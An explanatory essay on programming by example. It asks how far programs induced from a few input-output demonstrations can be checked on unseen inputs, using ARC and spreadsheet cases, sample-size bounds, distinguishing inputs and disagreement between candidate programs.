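# Checking induced programs on inputs beyond their demonstrations: testing, static analysis, proof and reading

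## Induced programs and the claim that they can be checked beyond their examples

Inductive program synthesis, or programming by example, is the automatic construction of a computer program from a small number of input-output pairs. A person with a rule in mind supplies these pairs, called demonstrations, and a system looks for explicit code that turns every input into its output. The resulting induced program is useful almost entirely for later inputs, for which nobody has supplied an output. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with deductive synthesis, which starts from a detailed description of what the program must do and uses theorem proving to arrive at the code. According to *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017), a formal description is often harder to write than the program itself, which is why modern systems generally rely on examples.

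Examples are easy to give, but they specify the output for only a handful of inputs. The intended function, the mapping the person had in mind, covers many more inputs, though not necessarily all. Someone who wants to extract the area codes from a column of phone numbers may never have considered what should happen when a cell is blank.

### Spreadsheet columns and coloured grids

The best-known product of this kind is FlashFill, which fills in an Excel column after the user has typed the first few cells. Gulwani (2011) described the method in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* after studying online Excel forums, where people asking for help mostly post examples. In one thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from untidy text. The user's early examples had a square bracket just before the number, so an expert sent a program that took the twelve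 characters after the first closing bracket. It failed on a row without a bracket. The expert's next program found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right, but it failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY. The expert then tried looking for the first stretch of text with the shape ???-???-????, where each question mark stands for any character, and the user was satisfied.

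Gulwani points out that the expert could equally have sent a program that accepts only digits in place of the question marks, or one that requires the first three digits to be 865. All of these programs behave alike on the kind of rows in that user's spreadsheet. The last would fail on a number with another area code, if one ever turned up. This much ambiguity is not unusual. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) say in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* that a huge number of programs can fit a given set of examples. For instance, a program could extract "706" from "425-706-7709" by taking the second number, the second-to-last run of letters and digits, or whatever is between the first hyphen and the last.

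Coloured grids are the other common setting. They come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system handles tasks it could not prepare for. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each task has two or more demonstration pairs, with a median of three, and one or more test inputs. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, shown as colours. The solver has to construct the complete output grid for each test input and gets two attempts. Every task follows a different logic. One might require loose blocks to fall to the bottom of the grid, while another might depend on symmetry or counting.

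### Writing the rule down, or going straight to the answer

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines two ways a learner can approach such a puzzle. In induction, the learner first finds a function f that reproduces the demonstrations, f(x_train) ≈ y_train, and then computes the answer as y_test = f(x_test). In transduction, the learner predicts y_test directly from the demonstrations and the test input, without constructing f. A transductive predictor is usually a neural network, and it produces an answer for one input without a rule that anyone could apply to other inputs.

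In a spreadsheet example, Devlin and colleagues give the demonstrations January→jan, February→feb and March→mar. One of their networks writes a program, roughly "take the first three characters and put them in lower case", and an ordinary interpreter then applies it to April. The other network receives the three pairs together with the word April and outputs a, p, r, one character at a time. The researchers can run the first network's program on January to see whether it returns jan, but the second network produces no program to run.

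Li and colleagues built an inductive and a transductive system for ARC, starting from the same language model and the same synthetic puzzles. The inductive system wrote Python functions from grid to grid, while the transductive system wrote out the answer grid. For the inductive system, they sampled up to 20,000 programs per task, ran each on the demonstrations and kept only those that reproduced them. They had no such filter for the transductive system, but it always gave an answer, whereas the search for a program sometimes found none.

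The two versions also mostly solved different problems. Code did better at counting, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. On the 400 validation tasks, the best inductive system solved 38 per cent, the best transductive system solved 43 per cent, and a combination that tried induction first and fell back on transduction solved 56.75 per cent. Anyone who insists on a program therefore gives up some correct answers, which is worthwhile only if the prospect of checking the program matters more.

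"Induction" means different things in different papers. Devlin and colleagues use "program induction" for a network that emits the answer directly, which Li and colleagues call transduction, and "program synthesis" for one that writes code. The ARC literature has settled on Li and colleagues' usage, in which induction always produces an explicit function.

### Four programs for three demonstrations

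A toy case small enough to work through on paper shows what a filter of this kind leaves open. Suppose the demonstrations are [3,1,2]→3, [5,4]→5 and [7]→7, and a system returns one of these four Python programs:

```python
def A(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

def B(xs):
    return xs[0]

def C(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
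        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

def D(xs):
    table = {(3, 1, 2): 3, (5, 4): 5, (7,): 7}
    return table.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

Program A starts with the first element and keeps the largest number found so far. It returns 3 for [3,1,2], 5 for [5,4] and 7 for [7], in each case the number it started with. Program B returns the first element, which gives the same outputs because the largest number happens to come first in all three lists. Program C works like A but starts at 0. It also returns 3, 5 and 7, because the first element of each list is greater than 0 and no later element is larger. Program D looks up the whole list in a table that contains only the three demonstrations, and it returns 0 for any other list.

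All four programs are consistent with the three pairs, but they differ on other inputs. Given [2,9], A and C return 9, B returns 2 and D returns 0. Most people would guess that the demonstrator wanted the largest number, but someone who wanted the first element could have written the same pairs.

Programs like D do occur in practice. The appendix to *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) reproduces a program for an ARC task, marked as incorrect, that is a table pairing whole input grids with whole output grids. Its first entry pairs a grid whose rows read 3, 1, 2 with one whose rows read 4, 5, 6. Programs with subtler faults than D's can also satisfy the demonstrations. Devlin and colleagues call consistency a necessary but not a sufficient condition, and about 9 per cent of the consistent programs that Li and colleagues sampled gave the wrong answer on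 the test input.

Someone who receives one of these programs can ask what it will do on a list that nobody has demonstrated, and whether that is what the demonstrator meant. For D and the list [2,9], the first question is quick to answer, and the answer is 0. The second question depends on the demonstrator's intention as well as on the code.

### Running the code and reasoning about it

Testing, one of two broad ways to find out what a program does, means running it on chosen inputs and examining the outputs. The tester needs an oracle, any source that can settle whether an output is correct for a given input, such as the demonstrator or an older program that does the same job. Each run establishes what happened on one input. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that testing cannot provide formal guarantees but remains crucial for systems whose failure would have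 severe consequences.

Static analysis means drawing conclusions from a program's text without running it. In Program B, for example, the one line that computes the output refers only to the first element, so changing the rest of a non-empty list cannot change the output. This conclusion holds for infinitely many lists.

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs, often random or malformed, to try to provoke a crash or other obvious failure. Property-based testing also generates its inputs, but compares each result with a property, a statement such as "the output is one of the numbers in the list" that a tester can check without knowing the correct output. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do on every allowed input. Reading means that a person studies the code to work out what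 it will do; *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) gives this as a reason to trust programs over neural networks for controlling an agent.

### The claim and its four premises

Researchers who favour induced programs often argue that they can be checked beyond their examples, and that a network which predicts outputs directly cannot. The survey *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) illustrates the argument with two characters. Alice asks questions to test Bob, who has learned to imitate a program but does not show it. No matter how many questions Bob answers correctly, Alice may wonder whether he has the program itself or only a close approximation. She would not need to ask any more questions if he gave her the program.

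Other versions of this claim vary considerably in strength. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) observes only that people can analyse an incorrect program to understand its error, and presents better safety and security as a conjecture. Tegmark and Omohundro go much further in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. They argue that such provable safety is the only route to controllable artificial general intelligence.

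Spelled out, the argument needs four premises.

1. The text of a program fixes its output on every input. This is an old idea in computer science. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program in a given environment "can, in principle, be found out from the text of the program itself". The output of program A on a list of a million numbers is already settled, even if nobody ever writes that list down.

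2. Tools can draw conclusions from that text about untried inputs. Hoare complained that programmers try their code on a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believe that it will always work, and he proposed deduction from axioms in place of that habit. A recent case comes from *Opening the AI black box* (2024), which describes a method for extracting programs from trained neural networks. One of the extracted programs adds binary numbers. Using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the researchers proved that it adds any binary numbers correctly, including all those outside the test set. *SEVerA* (2026) draws the same line for AI agents, between safety checks limited to the behaviour someone has observed and a proof that covers all inputs.

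3. For a neural predictor nothing comparable exists, so an outsider can only sample it, one input after another. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output in a general-purpose model, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that such a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, put the difference in terms of what a model can know about its own answers. In one experiment, a model that had recovered the exact rule behind a wave-like signal could identify the 56.3 per cent of distant queries that the training data already settled, while ensembles of deep networks were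 confidently wrong on those same queries. There is a dissenting tradition, for which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, supplies the motto that "neural networks are programs" and therefore open to automated proof.

4. Knowing what a program does tells us whether it is right. Advocates seldom state this premise, but Alice depends on it when she stops asking questions. Hoare called it the most important property of a program that it accomplishes the intentions of its user, and offered to prove this wherever those intentions can be described rigorously. With program B there is very little to know: it returns the first element of the list. According to the premise, a person who knows that much also knows whether B is the program the demonstrator wanted.

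## Programs that fit every demonstration and are still wrong

Programs A and B are a good test of the fourth premise, that knowing what a program does tells us whether it is right. We know exactly what both programs do. A returns the largest element of a list, and B returns the first. But we cannot tell from the code or the three demonstrations which program the demonstrator wanted.

The premise does hold if the demonstrator reads B and understands that it returns the first element, because the demonstrator can say at once whether that was the idea. Other readers, however careful, can learn what B does but not whether the demonstrator intended it.

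This would matter little if programs that fit every demonstration were nearly always right.

### How often a consistent program is wrong

ARC puzzles are convenient for measuring this because each has a test input whose correct output the solver does not see. "Wrong" here means that the program's output grid differs from the one the puzzle's author intended.

Li and colleagues' 2024 figure of about 9 per cent came from a small language model, with eight billion parameters, on the original ARC puzzles. In about half of the puzzles where some program fit every demonstration but was wrong, most of the programs that fit still produced the right grid, so a majority vote would have corrected the error. A vote could not be relied on in the rest.

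One of the wrong programs in their appendix recolours a purple shape according to its size: yellow for up to 10 pixels, green for 11 to 20, red for 21 to 30 and orange for anything larger. It also erases a blue figure. The thresholds fit every demonstration, but the program fails on the test input. Anyone who reads the code can tell that a purple shape of 25 pixels will turn red, but they cannot tell from this that the rule is wrong.

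Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, give newer figures for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. They used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The model reasoned about a puzzle, wrote its answer grid, and then wrote the same transformation as a Python function, which the researchers ran on all the demonstrations. Of 344 such programs, 98 reproduced every demonstration. Of those, 76 were right on the test input and 22 (22 per cent) were wrong. When they repeated the measurement with a fine-tuned version of the model and a tighter limit on its reasoning, 37 of 172 programs fitted every demonstration, and 27 of the 37 were right on the test input.

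Fitting the demonstrations was still good evidence that a program was correct. The same model's individual answer grids were right less often, only a little more than a third of the time. Part of that difference must come from easy puzzles, where a program is more likely to fit the demonstrations.

The rates of 9 per cent and 22 per cent come from different puzzles, different models and different ways of collecting programs, so they don't show a trend. Li and colleagues sampled thousands of programs for each puzzle, while Nguyen and Trinh sampled two for each test input. Frontier models now score far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than this 27-billion-parameter model does, and they may well write fewer wrong programs that fit the demonstrations.

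People also arrive at wrong rules. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to recover these rules as programs. They started from a correct program for each ARC task and had a language model propose changes to a few of its lines. They kept an altered program only if it produced the same wrong grid as a person, allowing for a slip of one or two cells on larger grids. They reproduced 49.1 per cent of 7,402 wrong answers, after setting aside blank grids, copied grids and near misses. The altered programs differed from the correct one by fewer than three line edits on average.

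The researchers then ran these programs on the demonstrations. In one task, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead. This program works for the first two demonstrations but fails on the third, so testing it on all three would have revealed the mistake. Most of the errors could have been caught this way. Only 1.7 per cent of the reproduced answers came from rules that fitted every demonstration, and LeGris and colleagues call such rules arguably as valid as the intended one. For Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model they tested, the share was 6.7 per cent. A plausible reason is that a better solver has already rejected the rules that fail a demonstration, so more of its remaining errors come from rules that fit them all. The method searches only near the correct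 program, so it may miss very different rules.

Filtering on the demonstrations therefore removes many errors, but it does not catch a program written to pass the filter. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes a contest for programs that solve ARC tasks. The organisers expected many entries to copy the known outputs into the code, as program D does. They generated hundreds of new pairs for each task, 100,000 in total, and accepted only programs that got all of them right.

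New inputs do not catch every wrong program either. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems write programs in Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases. Both coding agents in the study wrote programs that fitted the demonstration but failed on new inputs. To measure how well the new inputs caught errors, the researchers damaged correct programs, for example by deleting a rule. One new input per task exposed 1,246 of 1,521 damaged programs, and the full set exposed 1,440. Some of the remaining 81 may behave exactly like the originals.

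### How many examples would be enough

If several programs fit all three demonstrations, the natural remedy is to ask for more demonstrations. In *SYNGUAR*, Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) worked out how many more are needed, using a spreadsheet-style task in which the program must find the first four words in a line of text and replace whatever separates them with commas. Their system searches a small language whose programs join pieces of text. Each piece is either a fixed string or a stretch of the input, and the program locates the ends of a stretch by counting characters or by looking for a pattern such as the end of a word.

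After one example, about 10^42 programs in this language were still consistent. A second example cut the number to about 10^20, and after the fourth it was 304,128. The program that the system returned after two examples took the first two characters of the line instead of looking for words, because in both examples the first separator happened to come after two characters. The fifth, ninth and tenth examples eliminated no programs. After twelve examples, 18 programs remained.

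Nothing yet guarantees that a program picked from these 18 is any good. For that, Wang and colleagues use a result that Blumer and colleagues published in 1987. It gives a sufficient number m of further examples:

m > (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

H is the set of programs that are still consistent, and |H| is its size. ε (epsilon) is the error rate the user will tolerate, meaning the share of inputs on which the chosen program may differ from the intended function. δ (delta) is the acceptable risk of choosing a program whose error rate exceeds ε. The logarithms are natural.

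To derive the formula, call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that a bad program gets one random example right is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets m independent examples right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad programs, so the chance that any of them gets all m right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be smaller than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

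For 18 programs, an error rate of 5 per cent and a risk of 2 per cent, ln 18 is about 2.89 and ln(1/0.02) is about 3.91. Their sum is about 6.80, and dividing it by 0.05 gives slightly more than 136, so 137 further examples are enough. These must be new because the first twelve were already used to narrow down H, so the total is 149. The same calculation for earlier stages of the search shows how the requirement falls.

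| Examples seen | Programs still consistent | Further examples needed (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | about 10^20 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | about 10^12 | about 630 |
| 4 | 304,128 | 331 |
| 6 | 864 | 214 |
| 8 | 144 | 178 |
| 12 | 18 | 137 |

The formula contains only the logarithm of |H|, so a set of programs about 10^40 times larger needs only about fifteen times as many examples. If someone chose a single program before seeing any of the new examples, |H| is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

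The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 98 per cent, the system returns a program that is wrong on no more than 5 per cent of inputs. The program may still differ from the intended function, and the guarantee does not establish whether it is correct on any particular input.

In practice the programs were usually better than the guarantee. Wang and colleagues tried 16 string tasks, such as changing the format of a date, and ran each one 32 times with different random examples, counting a program as correct only if it was equivalent to the target. With the guarantee, the system found a correct program in all 32 runs for 14 of the 16 tasks. With four random examples, it did not find a correct program in all 32 runs for any task, though it succeeded in 176 of the 512 individual runs (34 per cent), compared with 481 (94 per cent) with the guarantee.

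The method required an average of about 197 examples per task, which is more than anyone would type into a spreadsheet. A typical ARC task has three. The method suits cases in which an older program or another automatic oracle can produce correct outputs in bulk.

This also affects how to interpret the ARC figures. If most of the programs that fit three demonstrations are right, something besides the demonstrations must be favouring the right programs. Here it is the language model, which has learned from a great deal of earlier code and many earlier puzzles which rules people tend to have in mind. Wang and colleagues likewise consider older synthesizers unlikely to generalise from two to four examples without additional knowledge. Such knowledge is often good, but the formula does not account for it.

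### Why a richer language makes matters worse

The size of H depends on the language as well as on the examples. A small language might express only four functions of a list: the largest element, the smallest, the first and the last. Two of them, the largest and the first, fit the three demonstrations, and adding the pair [2,9]→9 would leave only the largest. Python can express those four functions and also program D, which could have any other number as its default instead of 0 and still fit the demonstrations. The set of consistent Python programs is therefore infinite, and the formula gives no finite number of examples until someone restricts the programs under consideration.

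Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) proved this observation in *Overfitting in Synthesis*. They define the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in a language that fit the given examples but violate the specification. If one language contains another, its potential for overfitting is at least as large, because it includes every wrong program from the smaller language that fits the examples. They also proved that for any number of examples m, if a language is expressive enough, every learner faces some solvable problem for which m examples are too few. If the set of inputs is finite and the language can express every function on them, some problem requires an example for every input.

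Their experiments used synthesizers that work in rounds. In each round, the synthesizer proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, and a checker compares it with a written specification. If the program violates the specification, the checker supplies an input that shows the error, which becomes a new example. The number of rounds therefore roughly indicates how many wrong but consistent programs the synthesizer proposed.

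On one problem, finding a condition that stays true throughout a loop, a synthesizer needed more rounds as its language became more expressive. It took 19 rounds with a language that could only compare numbers, 57 when the language included addition and subtraction, 76 when variables could be multiplied together, and 88 with general integer arithmetic. The most restricted language, which could only test whether two numbers were equal, could not express a solution.

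Besides causing overfitting, a richer language sometimes slowed the synthesizer down. Among the slowdowns across 180 problems, the number of rounds rose in 27 per cent and stayed the same in 67 per cent. When it stayed the same, the synthesizer was slower mostly because it had more programs to search through.

As a remedy, Padhi and colleagues propose running the search in several languages of different sizes at once, or interleaving them in a single search, and accepting the first program that meets the specification. All five synthesizers they tested failed on fewer problems with the parallel version. But their checker had a written specification, so it could reject a wrong program and start another round. Programming by example has no such specification, and a wrong program goes straight to the user.

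### What a preference for short programs adds

Many synthesizers prefer the shortest program that fits. Wang and colleagues built a version of this preference into a second system. It looks first for a program without if-statements, allows one only when no such program fits the examples, and then allows two. For one target program that needed no if-statement, 213 examples were enough to guarantee a choice from the simplest set. The same guarantee would have taken about 1,300 examples for the set with one if-statement and about 2,400 for the set with two.

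Limiting the search to short programs reduces the number of examples needed because there are few short programs. If a language uses 95 different characters, allowing programs to be one character longer multiplies their number by roughly 95, which adds about 91 examples to the requirement at an error rate of 5 per cent. The chance that some wrong program fits many examples by luck grows with the number of programs, from unlikely in a small set to probable in a very large one.

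This argument only counts programs, and gives no reason to think that people usually want short ones. Of the four programs for the three lists, B is the shortest, so a preference for brevity selects "return the first element", although most people would guess "return the largest". C is also shorter than A, because it starts from 0 instead of the first element. The ranking depends on the language too, since "return the largest" would be shorter than "return the first element" in a language that used one symbol for the largest element and two for the first. A preference for brevity does help exclude D, whose table needs another entry for every new demonstration.

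LeGris and colleagues found that, on tasks for which a person had written the correct program, the programs that reproduced people's wrong answers were on average 19.1 per cent shorter than the correct ones. Because their method tends to shorten programs anyway, they also ran it on correct answers as a control, and those programs became only 5.2 per cent shorter. In one task, the solver has to try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and keep the one that agrees with the surrounding cells. A program that always applies the same reflection reproduces a common wrong answer and does not need fourteen of the correct program's lines.

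Most of these simpler rules fail on at least one demonstration, so a synthesizer that runs its programs would reject them. Preferring short programs becomes dangerous when the intended rule has an exception that none of the demonstrations shows, because the program without the exception fits just as well and is shorter.

### Inputs unlike the examples

The formula also assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the inputs on which the program will later run, and the 5 per cent error rate refers only to that source. Wang and colleagues could arrange this because they generated their own examples, which for the 16 string tasks were random strings of 8 to 16 characters. The formula does not apply to demonstrations written by hand, because people tend to pick cases that are typical or easy to type.

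Even randomly drawn examples can fail to reveal a serious error. Suppose a shopkeeper wants the largest number in each list and draws a thousand examples at random from the shop's records, in which every figure is positive. A and C both return the right answer for every list in these records, so drawing more examples from them will never rule out C. Once the shop starts to record losses, C can fail. Given [-3, -1], A returns -1, while C returns 0, which is not in the list.

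## Finding inputs on which rival programs disagree

A tester can find the list [-3, -1] without knowing what the shopkeeper wanted, by looking for a list on which A and C give different outputs. Such a list is a distinguishing input, an input on which two programs that fit all the demonstrations give different outputs. Looking for one lets the tester test a program without a specification, by comparing the program with its rivals, the other programs that the demonstrator might have meant.

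### When a set of tests is good enough

*Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) uses a definition of reliable test inputs that goes back to a 1982 paper by Budd and Angluin. A set of test inputs is reliable for a program P, with respect to a correct program, if any error in P shows up on at least one of those inputs.

Testers seldom have a correct program to compare with, so the second definition uses a set of rivals instead. A set of tests is adequate for P with respect to the rivals if every rival that differs from P on any input also differs from P on at least one of the tests. If one of the rivals is correct, an adequate set is also reliable, even if the tester doesn't know which rival is correct. The three demonstrations are not adequate for A with respect to B, C and D, because all four programs give the same outputs on them.

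In 1983, Weyuker proposed a related criterion, that a set of tests is good if someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could infer the program from them. *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy* (Fraser and Walkinshaw, 2015) illustrates this with a program that assigns people to weight categories based on their height and weight. Five tests execute every branch and path of the code, which testers often take as a sign of thoroughness, but they miss a fault that makes the program label some people of normal weight as overweight. A decision tree inferred from these tests did not use weight at all, a clear sign that they had barely explored what the program does.

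Weyuker's idea applies directly to programming by example, because a demonstrator who picks examples to convey a rule is in effect writing a test set. If a system could just as easily infer program B as program A from three input-output pairs, those pairs are a poor test of either program.

### Finding a rival and then an input that rules it out

Bergadano and Gunetti turned this idea into a procedure. It needs the program P, a finite set of rivals, and an inducer, a system that can find a program in that set that fits given examples. It starts with no tests and repeats three steps.

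1. The inducer looks for a rival that gives the same outputs as P on all the tests so far. If there is none, the procedure stops and returns the tests.
2. A search looks for an input on which this rival and P differ.
3. If the search finds such an input, the procedure adds it to the tests. If the two programs agree on every input, the procedure removes the rival from the set, because it is only another way of writing P.

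In the first example, P merges two sorted lists but wrongly keeps both copies of a number that occurs in both. An early rival returned the first list, and merging [] with [1] ruled it out. The next returned the second list. After seven tests, the only rivals left were equivalent to P. One of the seven, merging [1] with [1], exposed the fault, because P returned [1,1] instead of [1]. A harder example, a program that inserts an element into a balanced search tree, took 15 tests. In both cases there were far too many rivals to list, but the inducer avoided going through them all by building a program one clause at a time.

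They also proved that the procedure always ends with an adequate set of tests if the set of rivals is finite and equivalence is decidable, meaning that some method can always determine whether two of the programs agree on every input. Each round eliminates at least one rival, because either the new test contradicts it or the procedure removes it, so a finite set eventually runs out. By then, every rival that differs from P on some input has failed at least one test. The proof also assumes that the inducer never overlooks a rival that fits.

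Both conditions are hard to meet for ordinary code. Infinitely many Python programs fit the same three demonstrations, and no method can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, although solvers can do so for restricted kinds of program. Bergadano and Gunetti settled for an approximation, trying inputs until they reached a time limit. In the search-tree example, they accepted a rival as equivalent to P after comparing the two on every kind of insertion into balanced trees of height three or less.

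The four list programs are simple enough to do this by hand. Two lists are enough to tell them all apart.

| Program | Output for [-2,-1] | Output for [1,2] |
|---|---|---|
| A (largest element) | -1 | 2 |
| B (first element) | -2 | 1 |
| C (largest, starting from 0) | 0 | 2 |
| D (lookup table) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose C is the program under test, A, B and D are its rivals, and the three demonstrations are the first tests. The inducer first proposes A, and the list [-2,-1] separates it from C. The same list rules out B but not D, which returns 0 as C does. The inducer then proposes D, and [1,2] rules it out. The five tests are adequate for C with respect to these three rivals.

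No single list can distinguish C from both A and D. A and C differ only on lists that contain no number that is 0 or greater, and on every such list C and D both return 0.

Whether the tests are adequate also depends on which rivals the tester considered. A program that returns the largest of the first three elements gives the same outputs as A on all five tests, and only a longer list, such as [1,2,3,4], can separate them. The procedure has found an input, [-2,-1], that makes C's fault easy to see, but someone still has to say that 0 is the wrong output to establish that C is faulty.

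### A statistical version

*Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* (Walkinshaw, 2011) replaces exact adequacy with approximate adequacy. A learner infers a model of the program from one set of tests. The tester then draws a second set from the same source and measures how often the model mispredicts the program's output. If the error rate is below a chosen limit ε, the first set is approximately adequate.

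The formula for a sufficient number of random examples also works for random tests, with |H| as the number of models that could fit the tests, but it can give far more tests than necessary. One of Walkinshaw's examples is a system that accepts or rejects sequences of up to seven symbols from an alphabet of three. There can be as many as about 1.5 × 10^7722 candidate models. For an error rate of 5 per cent and a risk of 2 per cent, the formula gives about 356,000 random tests, whereas trying every possible sequence would take only 3,280.

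The formula also does not apply when testers choose their tests deliberately, as they usually do, and they may have fewer than ten tests. Fraser and Walkinshaw therefore divide a single set of tests into parts and, for each part, infer a model from the other parts and check it on that one. The score can still be misleadingly high. For the weight program, 76 tests that covered only underweight and normal people scored 0.97 out of 1 but reached only 40 per cent of the branches. The researchers combined this score with branch coverage, and on 18 pieces of Java code the resulting tests found more faults than tests built for coverage alone. They do not settle how a tester would know whether the outputs are correct.

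### Using a language model to find the input

The second step of the procedure, finding an input that separates two programs, can be the hardest. Almost any list separates A from D, but random lists might never separate two programs that differ only when the same number occurs four times in a row. Looking at the code helps in such cases.

*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) describes ProbeGen, which uses a language model to find inputs on which two programs disagree. Given both programs, the model generates inputs meant to make their outputs differ. ProbeGen runs the programs on these inputs and returns the outputs to the model, which tries again if the programs agree on every input. An input that produces different outputs proves that the programs differ, however it was found, because anyone can run both programs and compare. If the model finds no such input,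 the programs may still differ.

The researchers tried ProbeGen on about 10,000 model-written solutions to Python exercises, comparing each with the exercise's reference solution and allowing at most 21 calls to the model per comparison. ProbeGen found an apparently important difference in 24.3 per cent of the solutions that had passed the exercise's own unit tests. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated the true figure at 18.7 per cent. The search also missed errors, since more than one in ten of the solutions for which it found no difference failed the unit tests.

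The hand check was necessary because many differences don't matter. For example, one program may raise an error on a negative number of students while another returns nonsense, but the exercise doesn't cover that case. Other differences are debatable. One exercise was to count the occurrences of a string in a text, ignoring case. Two solutions differed on the Greek letters ΣΣ, because Python converts them to σς when it lower-cases the whole string but to σσ when it handles each letter separately. Allamanis and Yin note that this difference might be irrelevant in a student exercise but significant in software used in several countries.

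*BACE* (2026) uses a similar search while generating code. When two candidate programs have behaved identically so far, a language model writes a script that produces random inputs likely to make their outputs differ. Each input that does so becomes two provisional tests, one for each program's output. If the task allows only one correct output per input, at least one of the two tests must be wrong, and the system has to use other evidence to determine which.

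### Asking the demonstrator

In programming by example, the user who gave the demonstrations is usually the best source of evidence for choosing between rival programs. Allamanis and Yin suggest showing users several candidate programs together with concrete inputs on which they differ, an idea that earlier researchers had explored for programming by example. The user then only has to judge outputs, not read code.

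Choosing among A to D takes at most two questions. If the demonstrator gives -1 as the output for [-2,-1], only A remains, and if the answer is -2, only B remains. If the answer is 0, C and D remain, and asking about [1,2] separates them. Any other number means that none of the four programs is right.

Well-chosen questions can replace many random examples. Wang and colleagues' system needed 137 more random examples when 18 consistent programs were left. If each question used an input on which the remaining programs disagree, every answer would eliminate at least one of them. Only one behaviour would remain after at most 17 answers, and five could be enough if each question split the remaining programs roughly in half.

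The 137 random examples limit the error rate of whichever program survives, even if the intended function is not among the 18 programs. The 17 chosen questions give no such limit, and after them the surviving program is known to be right only if one of the 18 was right to begin with.

The demonstrator may also have no answer. Distinguishing inputs are often odd, and a shopkeeper whose figures are all positive may never have thought about [-2,-1]. It is still useful to learn that such a list cannot occur, because the difference between A and C is harmless as long as that remains true.

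### Disagreement as evidence of error

Even when there is nobody to ask, or too many programs to ask about, disagreement between programs is evidence that something is wrong. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) worked out how much we can infer from it.

They consider a system that writes programs with some randomness, as language models do, and an input generator, a procedure that produces test inputs. Draw two programs f₁ and f₂ independently for the same task, and one input x from the generator. The incoherence I is the probability that the two programs disagree on that input, and the error E is the probability that one such program gives the wrong output. If f* is the intended function,

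I = P(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)) and E = P(f₁(x) ≠ f*(x)).

Incoherence is at most twice the error. If f₁ and f₂ give different outputs on x, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, each of which is E because the system drew both programs in the same way. Therefore I ≤ 2E, so the error is at least half the incoherence.

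Suppose a system returns A, B, C and D equally often, and the generator produces [-2,-1] and [1,2] equally often. On either list, two of the programs share an output and the other two each have their own. Two random draws therefore agree with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8 and disagree with probability 5/8, so the error is at least half that, 5/16, or about 31 per cent. The actual error is 5/8 if the demonstrator wanted the largest element and 3/4 if they wanted the first. The bound holds in both cases and can be computed without knowing which element the demonstrator wanted.

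Valentin and colleagues measured incoherence for 16 language models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task from a written description instead of demonstrations, and the researchers compared the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks where a model's programs made some error, the programs disagreed with each other on 69 per cent of the MBPP tasks and 66 per cent of the HumanEval tasks. A disagreement shows that some of the ten programs are wrong but does not identify them.

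Adding programs raised the detection rate more than adding inputs did. With GPT-4o on MBPP, it was 40 per cent with two programs per task, 72 per cent with ten and 81 per cent with fifty. Increasing the number of inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 added only about three percentage points.

If each input has exactly one correct output, two programs that disagree cannot both be right, so the method never produces a false positive. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, point out that many tasks allow several correct outputs. If the task is to return any positive number from a list, one program may return 1 and another 3, and both are right. They cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of programming-contest problems have more than one correct output. Disagreement is also not evidence of error when the intended function does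 not cover the input, such as a negative number of students.

### When the programs share a mistake

Under the inequality, high incoherence proves that there are errors, but zero incoherence doesn't rule them out, however many there are, because a system that always returned the same wrong program would never disagree with itself. On the MBPP tasks where a model's programs never disagreed, the average error was still 19 per cent, compared with 30 per cent over all tasks.

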